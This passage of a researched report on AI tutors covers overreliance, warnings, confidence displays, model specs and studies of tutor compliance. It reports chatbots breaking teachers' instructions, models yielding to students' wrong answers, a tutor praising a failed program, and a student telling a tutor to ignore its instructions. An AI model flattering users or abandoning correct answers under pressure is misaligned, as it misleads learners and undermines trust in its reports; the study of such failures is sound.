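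The warned students asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They made about as many errors as the others and spent about as long on each step. The evidence for the difference in hints is moderate (p = 0.02, in a study that tested three outcomes). Only the warned students were also advised to think critically, which may have contributed to the difference.

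Asking for more hints could be a sign of caution, since a student who doubts one hint may want another to see whether the two agree. It could also be a sign of dependence, if the warning made students less sure of their own work. Nagashima and colleagues consider both possibilities. In either case, the extra hints weren't an independent check, because they also came from Maddox, the source students had just been told to doubt. Test scores could have shown whether the extra hints helped, but the researchers didn't report them, and class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test. The trial also couldn't show whether a warning helps students catch errors, because the hints contained none.

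Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students, who chose between two diagnoses in each of three deliberately ambiguous cases. Students then saw feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, that supported whichever diagnosis they had not chosen. They changed their answers 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. This result is less conclusive than the title implies, because it is compatible with the warning either halving or doubling the odds of a change. The students also trusted the AI so little that a warning could hardly have lowered their trust further.

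More thorough instruction about AI doesn't fully protect people from its errors either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the errors' effect.

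Seeing real errors might teach students more than a warning does. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students. Those who had repeatedly come across court cases invented by AI scored 4.2 out of 5 for how much they checked its output, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. But checking more may be why they found the invented cases, because a student who never looks up a citation is unlikely to find out that it is fake.

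### Doubting every answer

A tutor can also express doubt within its answers. In a 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues, a chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers concluded that such a chatbot needs to signal uncertainty more credibly and keep learners engaged when they stop relying on it.

If a student doubts every answer equally, her doubt can't help her tell right answers from wrong ones. Agreement from Goldman's devoted follower is no help for the same reason, since he is as likely to agree with a wrong answer as a right one. The student can only trust everything a little less, including explanations she would have learned from.

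In the same experiment, shorter replies helped learners detect errors of logic but did not lead them to use other resources more. This makes sense, because a reader can find a gap in an argument by reading it, and a shorter argument is easier to follow. But if a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle, a shorter reply won't expose the mistake.

### Confidence that varies with the answer

A warning is more useful if it appears only on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a student has time to check 100. If every answer carries the same warning and she picks at random, she will check about five wrong ones. Now suppose the tutor marks 100 answers as doubtful, and 30 of those are wrong. By checking the marked answers, she can find 30 errors instead of about five, even though the other 70 marked answers are correct.

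Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time. But even perfectly calibrated scores may not help students choose which answers to check. This tutor could be perfectly calibrated by giving all 1,000 answers a score of 95%, and students would then have no way to tell from the scores which answers were more likely to be wrong.

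Students also have to know what the score means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used AI at least weekly. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

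The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a single question. One of the questions asked for the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons on a frictionless surface. The chatbot either correctly divided 4 by 2 to get 2 metres per second squared or wrongly multiplied them to get 8. Most screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

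Among people who saw such a sign, accuracy ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. An arbitrary label therefore affected people's judgments about as much as whether the answer was right, though neither had much effect. When people learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell further if the chatbot had seemed confident. The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have checked the answer.

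In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) did record whether participants checked the answers they were given. They gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions, each with an AI model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the other groups saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

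Scores for each step reduced checking. Participants who saw them opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for participants who saw no scores. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time instead of 67%). None of the scores made people's final answers more accurate. A detailed display of doubt may make people think someone has already checked the answer. It's also unclear how good the scores were, since AI models are often overconfident when they are wrong and the researchers didn't select answers for having good scores, so better scores might have helped more.

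A warning can also be specific without giving a score for each answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is limited. "This tutor often misreads graphs" is more useful than "this tutor can make mistakes" because a student then knows which answers to check.

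### Explanations that persuade

A tutor's explanations persuade students, even though showing reasoning they can inspect seems to claim less authority than only stating an answer. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. After a short lesson on praise, participants judged whether tutors' comments praised students effectively, for example by crediting effort instead of just saying "good job".

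Each participant judged some comments alone and others with verdicts from GPT-4, chosen so that 80% were right. Some verdicts came with written reasons, some with the relevant words highlighted, and some with both. The table shows how often people judged a comment wrongly. The first two columns of figures show overreliance and the last two show underreliance, except in the top row, where people saw no verdict.

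| What people saw | Tutors, AI wrong | Others, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Others, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict and reasons | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

The comments that GPT-4 misjudged were hard for people too, but its wrong verdicts misled both groups further. Written reasons made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Highlighting had no significant effect in either case. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, and both slowed people down.

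The tutors rejected more of the wrong verdicts than the other participants did, but also more of the right ones. They averaged 71% correct, compared with 75% for the others. Both groups would have scored 80% by accepting every verdict, as Raz's track-record argument predicts. This supports deferring when the aim is to sort comments, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone became better at judging praise.

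Bad explanations may hurt beginners more than good ones help them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones didn't significantly raise it. Students who saw no explanation got only 21% of the questions right, so the material may have been too hard for a good explanation to help.

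Explanations can expose errors if readers notice that something is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with prepared AI answers. People accepted wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and still accepted them 70% of the time when it contradicted itself. One self-contradictory answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave population figures that put the share closer to half.

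### Giving students something to check

Links to sources worked better in the same experiment. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without explanations and links:

| What the answer included | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

People accepted wrong bare answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links on their own increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, and a general warning can't be expected to do both. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway. The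 links in this study were also real and mostly relevant, which is not true of every chatbot's links.

Although links alone did best against wrong answers, a student may get more answers right with an explanation as well. It depends on how often the tutor is right:

share correct = tutor's accuracy × share correct when it is right + (1 − tutor's accuracy) × share correct when it is wrong

These results imply that with a tutor that is right 95% of the time, people would answer about 71% of questions correctly with links alone (0.95 × 73.4 + 0.05 × 31.8) and 77% with both links and explanations. Links alone do better only if the tutor is right less than about 57% of the time. This calculation assumes that people would treat a reliable tutor's answers as they treated these, half of which were wrong, and it measures correct answers rather than learning. But it suggests that removing explanations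 to prevent overreliance would do more harm than good when the tutor is reliable.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students interacted with an AI model during a science task, at least in the short term. It argues that students need practical skills as well as knowledge of how AI works, because students who can evaluate an explanation may not think to do so when an answer looks confident.

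The pop-up could have told Maddox's students to check their answers by putting x and y back into both equations. If the equations are x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, an answer of x = 4 and y = 1 fits the first but not the second. A student who has learned to do this doesn't need to know how often the tutor makes mistakes, and she has a reason to do something besides ask it for another hint. A trial could compare this instruction with a general warning by planting a few errors in the tutor's responses and then testing students without it.

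### Answering before the tutor does

Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions, Buçinca and co-workers found that prompts of this kind, which they called cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks (2026)* points out that earlier research mostly used multiple-choice decisions with one right answer, so its findings may not apply to essays.

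The medical students in the ChatGPT trial all chose a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and they kept their own about 85% of the time. Kıyak and colleagues note that the students gave the advice about half as much weight as people typically do in such experiments. Committing to an answer may have made the students less willing to change it, but the trial can't show this because no group saw the AI's advice first.

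When the tutor is good, students who stubbornly keep their own answers make more mistakes. The student who gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone would get 95 right by always deferring to her tutor. If she kept her own answer in 85% of their disagreements, as the medical students did, she would get only about 65 right.

Pitts and colleagues suggest a different prompt, one that makes students justify following an AI's suggestion. Students in their programming experiment were somewhat aware of their own overreliance (a correlation of 0.36), and such a prompt might build on that awareness. *Think Before You Accept (2026)* applies the idea to writing by having 64 students give written reasons for accepting or rejecting flawed AI suggestions. However, a student can justify her choice by repeating the tutor's reasons, which she can't do if she has to answer before seeing the tutor's answer.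 If the two answers then differ, she knows where a check is needed and can apply it to both.

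## How are AI tutors told to behave, and do they comply?

Written instructions largely determine whether an AI tutor waits for a student's attempt, gives a hint or hands over the answer. The company that trains the model sets out how it should behave in general. A school or software firm may add instructions for one course, and the student makes requests in the chat.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

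OpenAI publishes its general instructions as the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models grow more capable, they need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency, which models should strengthen, as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Understanding and choice can conflict in tutoring, such as when a student asks for the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Giving her the answer respects her choice, but a hint would do more for her understanding. Being faithful to her intent doesn't settle which to give, because she intends both to finish the worksheet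 tonight and to pass algebra.

The Spec does address users who might want something different after more thought. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main passage. A model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately, and it can raise these points. But it should not act on a guess about where that thinking would lead as if the user had already chosen it. OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone really wants. On this reading, ChatGPT could remind the student of her test on Friday and offer a hint, but it would give her the answer if she still wanted it.

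OpenAI took a similar position before the reorganisation. According to its *our approach to the model spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on what OpenAI thought was good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. A general chatbot that decided all its users should be learning would be a small example of this.

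The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't always follow it. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters.

### How Anthropic and Google differ

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgment. Under the constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse doing so on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it unless they have said they want to improve their skills. People can also reasonably depend on sources they can't check, such as a doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust responds to how reliable the source is. This view is close to how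 philosophers such as Fricker understand epistemic autonomy.

Both companies therefore ask their models to consider what a user would want on reflection, but they use the answer differently. OpenAI's model may raise the point but must then leave the decision to the user. Anthropic treats whether the user would endorse the help on reflection as part of the test of whether it is good for her. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The two approaches might well produce the same reply to the late-night student. They are more likely to differ over a student who told the chatbot in September that she wanted to get better at algebra and has since asked only for answers.

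In its principles for LearnLM, Google assumes that the user is there to learn and calls for active learning, a manageable mental load, adaptation to the learner, curiosity, and reflection on one's own thinking. According to *EduWild*, Google's criteria for evaluating such tutors penalise both revealing the answer instead of guiding the student to it and withholding information unproductively. A tutor that answers "What is a p-value?" with a question may lose marks for withholding information.

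None of this guidance specifies exactly when a model should stop hinting. Google's criteria come closest because they count withholding too much as a failure, but the tutor still has to judge whether a particular student is thinking or stuck.

### Who controls the setting?

The general-purpose chatbots have modes for learners. OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025, Google launched Guided Learning in Gemini the following month, and Anthropic has a learning mode in Claude. All three lead students through a problem with questions and hints. OpenAI built study mode from custom instructions to the model, and students could turn it on and off during a conversation.

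A mode like this helps a student who has already decided to do the work herself, but it can't do much for one who wants to copy, since she can leave it in a second. Her school could instead use a tutor whose instructions she can't change. According to Newsroom America, the Spec lets OpenAI set the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits that remain. A school or company that builds a tutor on an OpenAI model counts as the developer. If the developer forbids full solutions, the tutor should withhold them even when the student insists.

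The first version of the Spec, in 2024, gave the example of a developer who had set up a ninth-grade algebra tutor to work step by step without giving away the solution. When a student told the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the recommended reply gave only hints. In ordinary ChatGPT, where no school has set such a rule, the same request should get the solution.

A fixed rule works only if someone turns it on. *EduWild* collected 217 chatbots that 85 educators in higher education had configured on Playlab, a non-profit platform. Playlab has a setting that discourages direct answers, which the educators had turned on for 18 of the chatbots, or 8%. Among the 35 that students or other intended users had used, the share was 23%. These low figures may partly reflect what the chatbots were for, since only about a quarter of all of them were mainly for learning, while many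 others answered questions about a course or helped staff draft materials. But teachers also tend to leave defaults alone, as most did in the Maryland trial.

Governments can change how AI tutors behave by default. In January 2026, the UK's Department for Education added cognitive development to its safety standards for AI products in schools, asking suppliers for products that give help gradually rather than a full answer straight away. Such standards can influence which products schools buy, but not which chatbots pupils use at home.

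### Do chatbots follow teachers' instructions?

*EduWild* gives the best picture of how chatbots behave once a teacher has written their rules. It examined 900 conversations between 35 of the chatbots and their intended users, who were all adults and mostly students. The researchers had each teacher's instructions, so they could compare them with what the chatbot did. They used an AI model to check the conversations for 29 kinds of failure. Two researchers agreed on labels for 45 test conversations, and the model's labels matched theirs about as well as one could hope, though some of the categories, such as giving too much information at once, are matters of opinion.

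The chatbots broke their instructions more often than they got facts wrong:

| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher required | 53.8% |
| Did something the teacher had forbidden | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Gave the full answer too early | 8.6% |
| Kept asking guiding questions when the student needed information | 5.7% |

A skipped step could be as minor as a missing summary at the end, or it could be asking what the student already knows. In 57% of the conversations where a chatbot gave the answer too early, it also began explaining without asking what the student knew or had tried.

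The 8.6% rate of early answers understates how often real tutors give them. The researchers counted an early answer only if the teacher wanted guided help, but they divided by all 900 conversations, including many with chatbots that had no reason to withhold anything. The failures were also concentrated in a few chatbots. One gave early answers in about 54% of its 113 conversations, which is roughly 61 of the 77 cases in the collection. Two others produced about four-fifths of the excessive questioning. An average is therefore a poor guide to the particular tutor a student is using, and a teacher would learn more by reading twenty of its conversations.

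The researchers then tried to fix the ten most used chatbots without changing the teachers' instructions. They added a short introduction, a list of what the teacher expected students to do, and a prompt against each of six common failures. Two hundred American college students, playing the intended user, each tried either an original chatbot or a fixed one. The average number of the six failures per conversation fell from 1.4 to 0.5. The share of conversations with forbidden actions fell from 12% to 5%. Excessive questioning, which wasn't one of the six failures, fell from 17.5% to under 1%.

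Early answers, by contrast, rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With a hundred people in each group, that rise could easily be chance, but a real increase is plausible because a chatbot told to ask fewer questions and keep things simple may well explain sooner. Skipped steps remained common, at 32%. The study didn't test learning, so it can't show whether a tutor that obeys its teacher teaches better, which depends on whether the teacher's instructions are good.

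### A tutor that never gave the solution

A tutor can also follow its main rule and still be a poor guide. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) watched 23 German children aged 9 to 13 work with a voice tutor for about 45 minutes in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. The children shared their screens with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, and talked to it through headsets. Its instructions were to act as a friendly computer science teacher and support the child without revealing the solution.

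None of the tutor's 1,170 turns about the tasks gave a complete solution, although the children asked for one twelve times. For comparison, *EduWild* cites a 2023 study in which 66% of ChatGPT's turns as a tutor gave away the answer. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that several turns together might have added up to a solution. In more than a quarter of its turns, the tutor gave a correct hint about the next step, and some of these hints were very specific. It told one child which block to drag and which block to put it under, and a child who followed ten such hints could build a working program without making any decisions.

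The children mostly followed the tutor's lead. About 91% of their remarks to it about the work were replies to something it had said, and the most common reply was "yes". None of them asked about a general programming idea. Over half of the tutor's turns contained an open question, so the children had chances to say more, but they were beginners and may not have had the words to explain what puzzled them.

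The tutor's larger problem was missing errors, which it did in 61.5% of the 603 turns in which it should have dealt with one. These 371 misses include repeats, because one misplaced block could count again each time the tutor overlooked it. The tutor missed only 15.7% of errors in a trial run, where an adult described one planted error at a time into a good microphone in a quiet room. Testing only under those conditions would have given a developer little idea of how the tutor would perform with six children talking at once.

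In one exchange, a child said the program hadn't worked at all, and the tutor replied that this was wonderful and that they had now programmed the square. The tutor sounded convincing throughout. Jacobs and colleagues judged 98% of its turns clear and natural, and about three-quarters of the children agreed that its voice was friendly and patient.

The children had watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong, and their teacher had encouraged them to question it. Nine of the 23 still said they trusted its answers to always be correct, and only seven said they had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense. Yet it missed real errors in every session but one, and in that one it reported eleven that didn't exist. The study had no comparison group, and one researcher taught the classes and did most of the coding, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Even so, the tutor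 followed the rule against revealing solutions, while many children still treated it as an authority.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Teachers mostly want a tutor to respond to how a student is thinking, and the answer alone can mislead the tutor about that. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a student working out (−8) − (−5). She takes 5 from 8 to get 3, then makes it negative "since there are negatives". Her answer, −3, is correct, but the same rule would give her −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. If the tutor replies "Correct!" to the first problem, an authority has confirmed her faulty rule.

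Expert raters found 343 right answers with flawed reasoning among 20,964 explanations that students had written on the mathematics site Eedi. Of these, 71% came from two of the 15 questions, where a common mistake happened to produce the right number. A teacher can prevent much of the problem by trying the usual mistakes on a question before setting it, and changing the numbers if one of them gives the right answer.

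The best model overall, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, recognised 51 of 61 such cases, or 84%. Two small models trained for the task caught fewer than 58%, though they were almost perfect at recognising wrong answers. They seem to have learned that a right answer means sound reasoning, which is nearly always true. Giving Gemini more time to think didn't help, and slightly lowered its overall score.

Gemini also wrongly flagged 6% of the students whose reasoning was sound. Because flawed reasoning behind a right answer is rare, these false alarms outnumber the correct flags. Imran and Bulathwela estimate 4.3 false alarms per correct flag, but that appears to treat every other response as a right answer with good reasoning, although 38% of the responses were wrong. Counting only right answers lowers the figure to about 2.6. Of 1,000 right answers, about 27 would rest on flawed reasoning, and Gemini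 would catch 22 or 23 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 58 of the 973 with sound reasoning.

That rate would be bad for a program that told students they had a misconception, but it matters less if the tutor only asks another question. After a correct −3, the tutor could set (−5) − (−8). This would take a student who understands subtraction about half a minute, and it would let a student who doesn't see that her rule fails without having to take the tutor's word for it. Imran and Bulathwela also think follow-up questions may be more practical than a verdict. But their test used written explanations, and a tutor that asks only for answers would have no reasoning to inspect.

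### Agreeing with a student who is wrong

A tutor can also confirm a child's wrong answer when the right one is visible on the screen. Jacobs and colleagues recorded an exchange in which a child said "yes" and the tutor then confirmed that two blocks were nested, although the shared screen showed they were not. The researchers can't tell whether the tutor misread the screen or accepted the child's word.

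An experiment can separate the two by asking a model the same question with and without a student's suggestion. Chuck Arvin did this in 2025 with five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, which newer models have since replaced. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 15 percentage points when the simulated student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by about as much when she mentioned the right one. The effect was strongest in the smallest model, at up to 30 points, compared with about 8 in GPT-4o. The rise is as worrying as the fall because both suggest that the models were moving toward whatever the student said, so their agreement was weaker evidence that she was right than it seemed.

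A tutor that gives way to a student's wrong answer without a reason undermines her epistemic autonomy, even though it may seem to respect her independence by not imposing its view. Epistemic autonomy depends on reasons, and disagreement from a more reliable source gave her a reason to doubt her answer. When the tutor yields, it replaces that evidence with a false report that it agrees, so she is still deferring to the tutor, but now in believing her own mistake.

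A student who gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right on her own would still get only 60 right with a tutor that gave in whenever they disagreed. In one respect she would be worse off than with no tutor, because the tutor would have endorsed all 40 of her errors.

OpenAI's warning about paternalism doesn't require a tutor to give way on facts either, such as whether 91 is prime. The warning concerns what the student wants and decides. A tutor would be overstepping if it kept arguing with her choice of essay topic or her decision to stop for the night. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also counts being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about among its five values, and a tutor that pretends to have changed its mind isn't being truthful.

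A tutor should change its answer when a student gives it a reason to, but not when she merely insists. The tutor is sometimes wrong, and a student who never wins an argument will learn to stop arguing. If she objects that her worksheet requires x to be greater than 2, that is new information, and the tutor should drop the solution x = 2 and explain why. If she only repeats that 91 is prime, the tutor can ask why she thinks so and suggest that she try dividing 91 by 7.

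## When should an AI tutor simply answer?

A tutor can follow its instructions and still do harm if the instructions don't suit the student. Whoever writes them has to choose what the tutor does by default, before it knows much about the student. It could answer as an authority, make the student reason first, or adapt its help to the student and withdraw it as she improves.

### Three defaults

The best argument for answering is that people usually know what they want. Many questions aren't exercises, and someone who asks how many millilitres are in a pint gains nothing from a hint. A reliable tutor that answers also leaves people with more true beliefs than they would reach alone. Simply answering looks much worse when the question is one the student is meant to practise on, as it was for the Turkish students who used GPT Base.

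Making students reason first rests on the opposite assumption, that they can't be relied on to choose to do so. The Turkish students never noticed that they had learned less. In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, England's education secretary defends this default by arguing that pupils learn when they make a genuine effort before getting help.

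*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a strict tutor for programming exercises. It gives increasingly revealing hints, and only the instructor can unlock the solution. The component that limits the help reads stored data about the student's progress and never what she writes, so she can't persuade it to give her more. But it also ignores a student who truthfully writes that she has finished and wants to compare solutions. According to the paper, strictness can backfire because students who are refused too often go back to chatbots without guardrails. The tutor therefore tries to revise a reply that gives away too much before refusing altogether, and its designers count excessive blocking as a failure.

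Adapting to the student fits the evidence that beginners need full guidance and advanced students do better with less. Students also say they want it. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), students who were stuck rarely wanted a direct answer, and most often preferred small hints that grew only as needed. But what students say they want is weak evidence of what they will use, as the experience with Khanmigo suggests.

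A student may work out that an adaptive tutor gives more help the more stuck she seems, and type "idk" three times to get the solution. The tutor then ends up giving answers to the students who most need practice. It can partly avoid this by responding to "idk" with a smaller task instead of more of the answer. For example, if she can't factor x² − 5x + 6, it can ask what 1 and 6 add up to.

Adapting is the best of the three policies, but it works well only when the tutor has good information about the student. A tutor with little information still has to favour either giving answers or withholding them.

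### Overriding what the student asked for

A tutor that withholds an answer overrides the student's request for her own good. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, a term Goldman introduced in 1991. His main example is the American courtroom, where judges keep some evidence from jurors because it would mislead them. Goldman compares this with parents who keep dangerous toys away from children, in a passage that Pritchard (2013) quotes in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*.

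Jurors are a poor model for students because courts exclude evidence that would lead jurors to a wrong verdict, whereas the solution to an equation would give a student the right answer. Withholding the solution makes sense only if it serves another purpose, such as helping the student understand the method or solve the next equation alone. Pritchard likewise argues that epistemic paternalism should aim at more than true beliefs.

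Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, gives the fullest defence of the practice. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, sets out its three defining conditions:

- The act interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as she sees fit.
- The person interfering doesn't consult her about it.
- The purpose is to make her better off epistemically, for example by improving her knowledge.

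Suppose a student asks for the answer and the tutor gives her a hint, without asking what she wants the answer for. The tutor clearly meets the last two conditions. It is less clear whether it interferes, since she can look elsewhere. It interferes more if her school has also blocked every other chatbot.

Giving an answer can be paternalistic too. Croce imagines Joseph, a young mathematician who works on a famous solved problem as if it were still open, to understand it deeply. His supervisor sees what he is doing and tells him the solution before he can speak. A tutor that answers by default will likewise sometimes give the full solution to a student who only wanted to know whether her first step was right.

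Ahlstrom-Vij thinks such interference is justified if it passes two tests. The available evidence must make it highly likely that everyone affected will benefit, compared with the alternatives. Other considerations, such as people's welfare, must support it or at least not count against it. Withholding answers from everyone fails the first test on present evidence. For instance, the AI tutor on NUMI made almost no difference to students who could move on whenever they liked.

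Croce relaxes the first test for individual cases. A teacher who holds back help with a geometry problem may have good reason to think this student will benefit, even without statistics. But the teacher needs to know the student, and expertise in the subject doesn't guarantee that. Joseph's supervisor, for example, is a great mathematician but has no idea what Joseph needs. Croce therefore rejects Goldman's suggestion that paternalism requires an expert.

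People could avoid the problem by asking for the help they need, but Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that they will, because they overestimate their own reasoning and see why others should take intellectual advice but not why they should. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, replies that a person's interests and state of mind affect what she can learn at a given moment, and that she usually knows these best. In his example, a chess coach knows more about what a trainee must eventually master, but the trainee may know that she can't take in new openings today and would gain more from puzzles. Simpson thinks the coach should offer advice and let her help direct the session.

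Students are bad at judging how much they have learned, but they know whether they are exhausted and what they are trying to do. A tutor should therefore ask about their aims and give them evidence about their progress. For example, it could point out that a student has looked up the last six answers and suggest that she try the seventh alone. The Chilean emails about how to use ChatGPT suggest that such advice can improve results without overriding the student.

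### Consent, age and the school

A tutor that gives only hints isn't imposing anything on a student who chose it. Croce mentions Joel Feinberg's view that a protective rule isn't paternalistic if the people it binds approve of it. But a student who turned on study mode in September may want the answer late one night in November, and it isn't obvious that the tutor should follow her earlier choice. She may have turned it on because she expected to be tempted, or she may not have foreseen having three essays due. She could settle this in advance by deciding when the tutor should give her the full solution, such as after one more attempt.

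Consent also has to come from the student being taught. Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) reports that English pupils raised the idea of a "schools mode" for AI. This suggests that some pupils would welcome limits, but they can't consent for a classmate. Predicting that the classmate will be grateful one day isn't enough either. Simpson quotes Ahlstrom-Vij's remark that many adults come to see the relevance of lessons they once found pointless, and asks how many others still find them pointless.

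A child's age gives her parents and teachers more right to decide for her, but it doesn't give a software company that right. Her age also doesn't justify withholding every answer. If a twelve-year-old asks what to do about a burn, the tutor should tell her at once.

A better justification for withholding answers to school exercises is that the school assigns them as practice and is responsible for what pupils learn. This also applies to adults at university, who have enrolled in a course and accepted its assignments. But the school's authority covers only schoolwork. If a pupil asks about volcanoes in the evening because she is curious, the tutor can just tell her. The school should also explain the rule to pupils, so that they know when the tutor is holding back and don't mistake this for ignorance.

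### An adult, a child and a nurse

Suppose a woman comparing loans asks for the formula for the monthly payment and says she doesn't want a lesson. The tutor should give it to her:

monthly payment = L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here L is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate and n is the number of payments. For £10,000 over five years at 6% a year, r is 0.005 and n is 60, so she would pay £193.33 a month. The tutor should simply answer because she wants to choose a loan, and she does not need to derive the formula to do that.

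The tutor can present the formula as settled and still offer her a quick check. On average she will owe about half the loan, so five years' interest should be roughly £5,000 × 0.06 × 5 = £1,500. Her payments add up to about £11,600, which includes £1,600 of interest. If she had entered the yearly rate by mistake, the formula would have given £619 a month, or £37,000 in all, and she would have known something was wrong.

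Suppose a twelve-year-old has to add 2/3 and 1/4 for homework. Under the standards in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a tutor should show a full solution only after the child has made a genuine attempt. That is a good default here because the school set the sum as practice.

However, under the standards, products should also not give complete worked examples by default. This conflicts with the evidence that worked examples help beginners most. The only stated exception is for reviewing what pupils already know, when worked examples are least useful. If the child has no method, the tutor should show her how to do a different sum in full, such as 1/2 + 1/3 = 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6, and leave the homework to her.

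If a student adds 2/3 and 1/4 by adding the numerators and the denominators, and gets 3/7, the tutor can ask whether 3/7 is more or less than a half. It is less, but 2/3 is already more than a half, so the sum can't be 3/7. The tutor should be sure of the arithmetic, but this comparison lets the student see the mistake for herself instead of relying on the tutor's word.

A nursing student's question may affect someone outside the lesson. Suppose she has to give a 20 kg child an imaginary drug at 5 mg per kg. The drug is a liquid containing 50 mg per ml, and she asks whether 20 ml is right. The child needs 100 mg, which is 2 ml. The tutor should say at once that 20 ml is ten times the dose she described, that she must not give it, and that she should check with her supervisor or a pharmacist.

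When a student misplaces a decimal point in a medical calculation, asking her to look at it again would be good teaching in a classroom, but indefensible if she were at a patient's bedside. The tutor often can't tell where she is. Because the error could harm a patient, the tutor should warn her first and go through the calculation afterwards.

The tutor should claim more authority when it tells her to stop than when it tells her to go ahead, because stopping her wrongly usually loses a few minutes, while approving a dose wrongly could kill the child. Correct arithmetic isn't enough to approve a dose, since the tutor hasn't seen the prescription or the patient's other medicines. For a general chatbot, drug doses probably also fall under Lange's exception for fields in which nobody has validated the system. If her messages suggest that she is asking about a dose for herself, the tutor should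 set the lesson aside. Connected by Data notes that the English standards expect products to detect signs of distress and direct learners to human help.

### The proof of something else

A student wants to prove that if n² is even, then n is even. She writes that if n = 2k, then n² = 4k², which is even, and says the proof is complete. The tutor objects that she has proved the converse, that even numbers have even squares. She insists her proof is fine.

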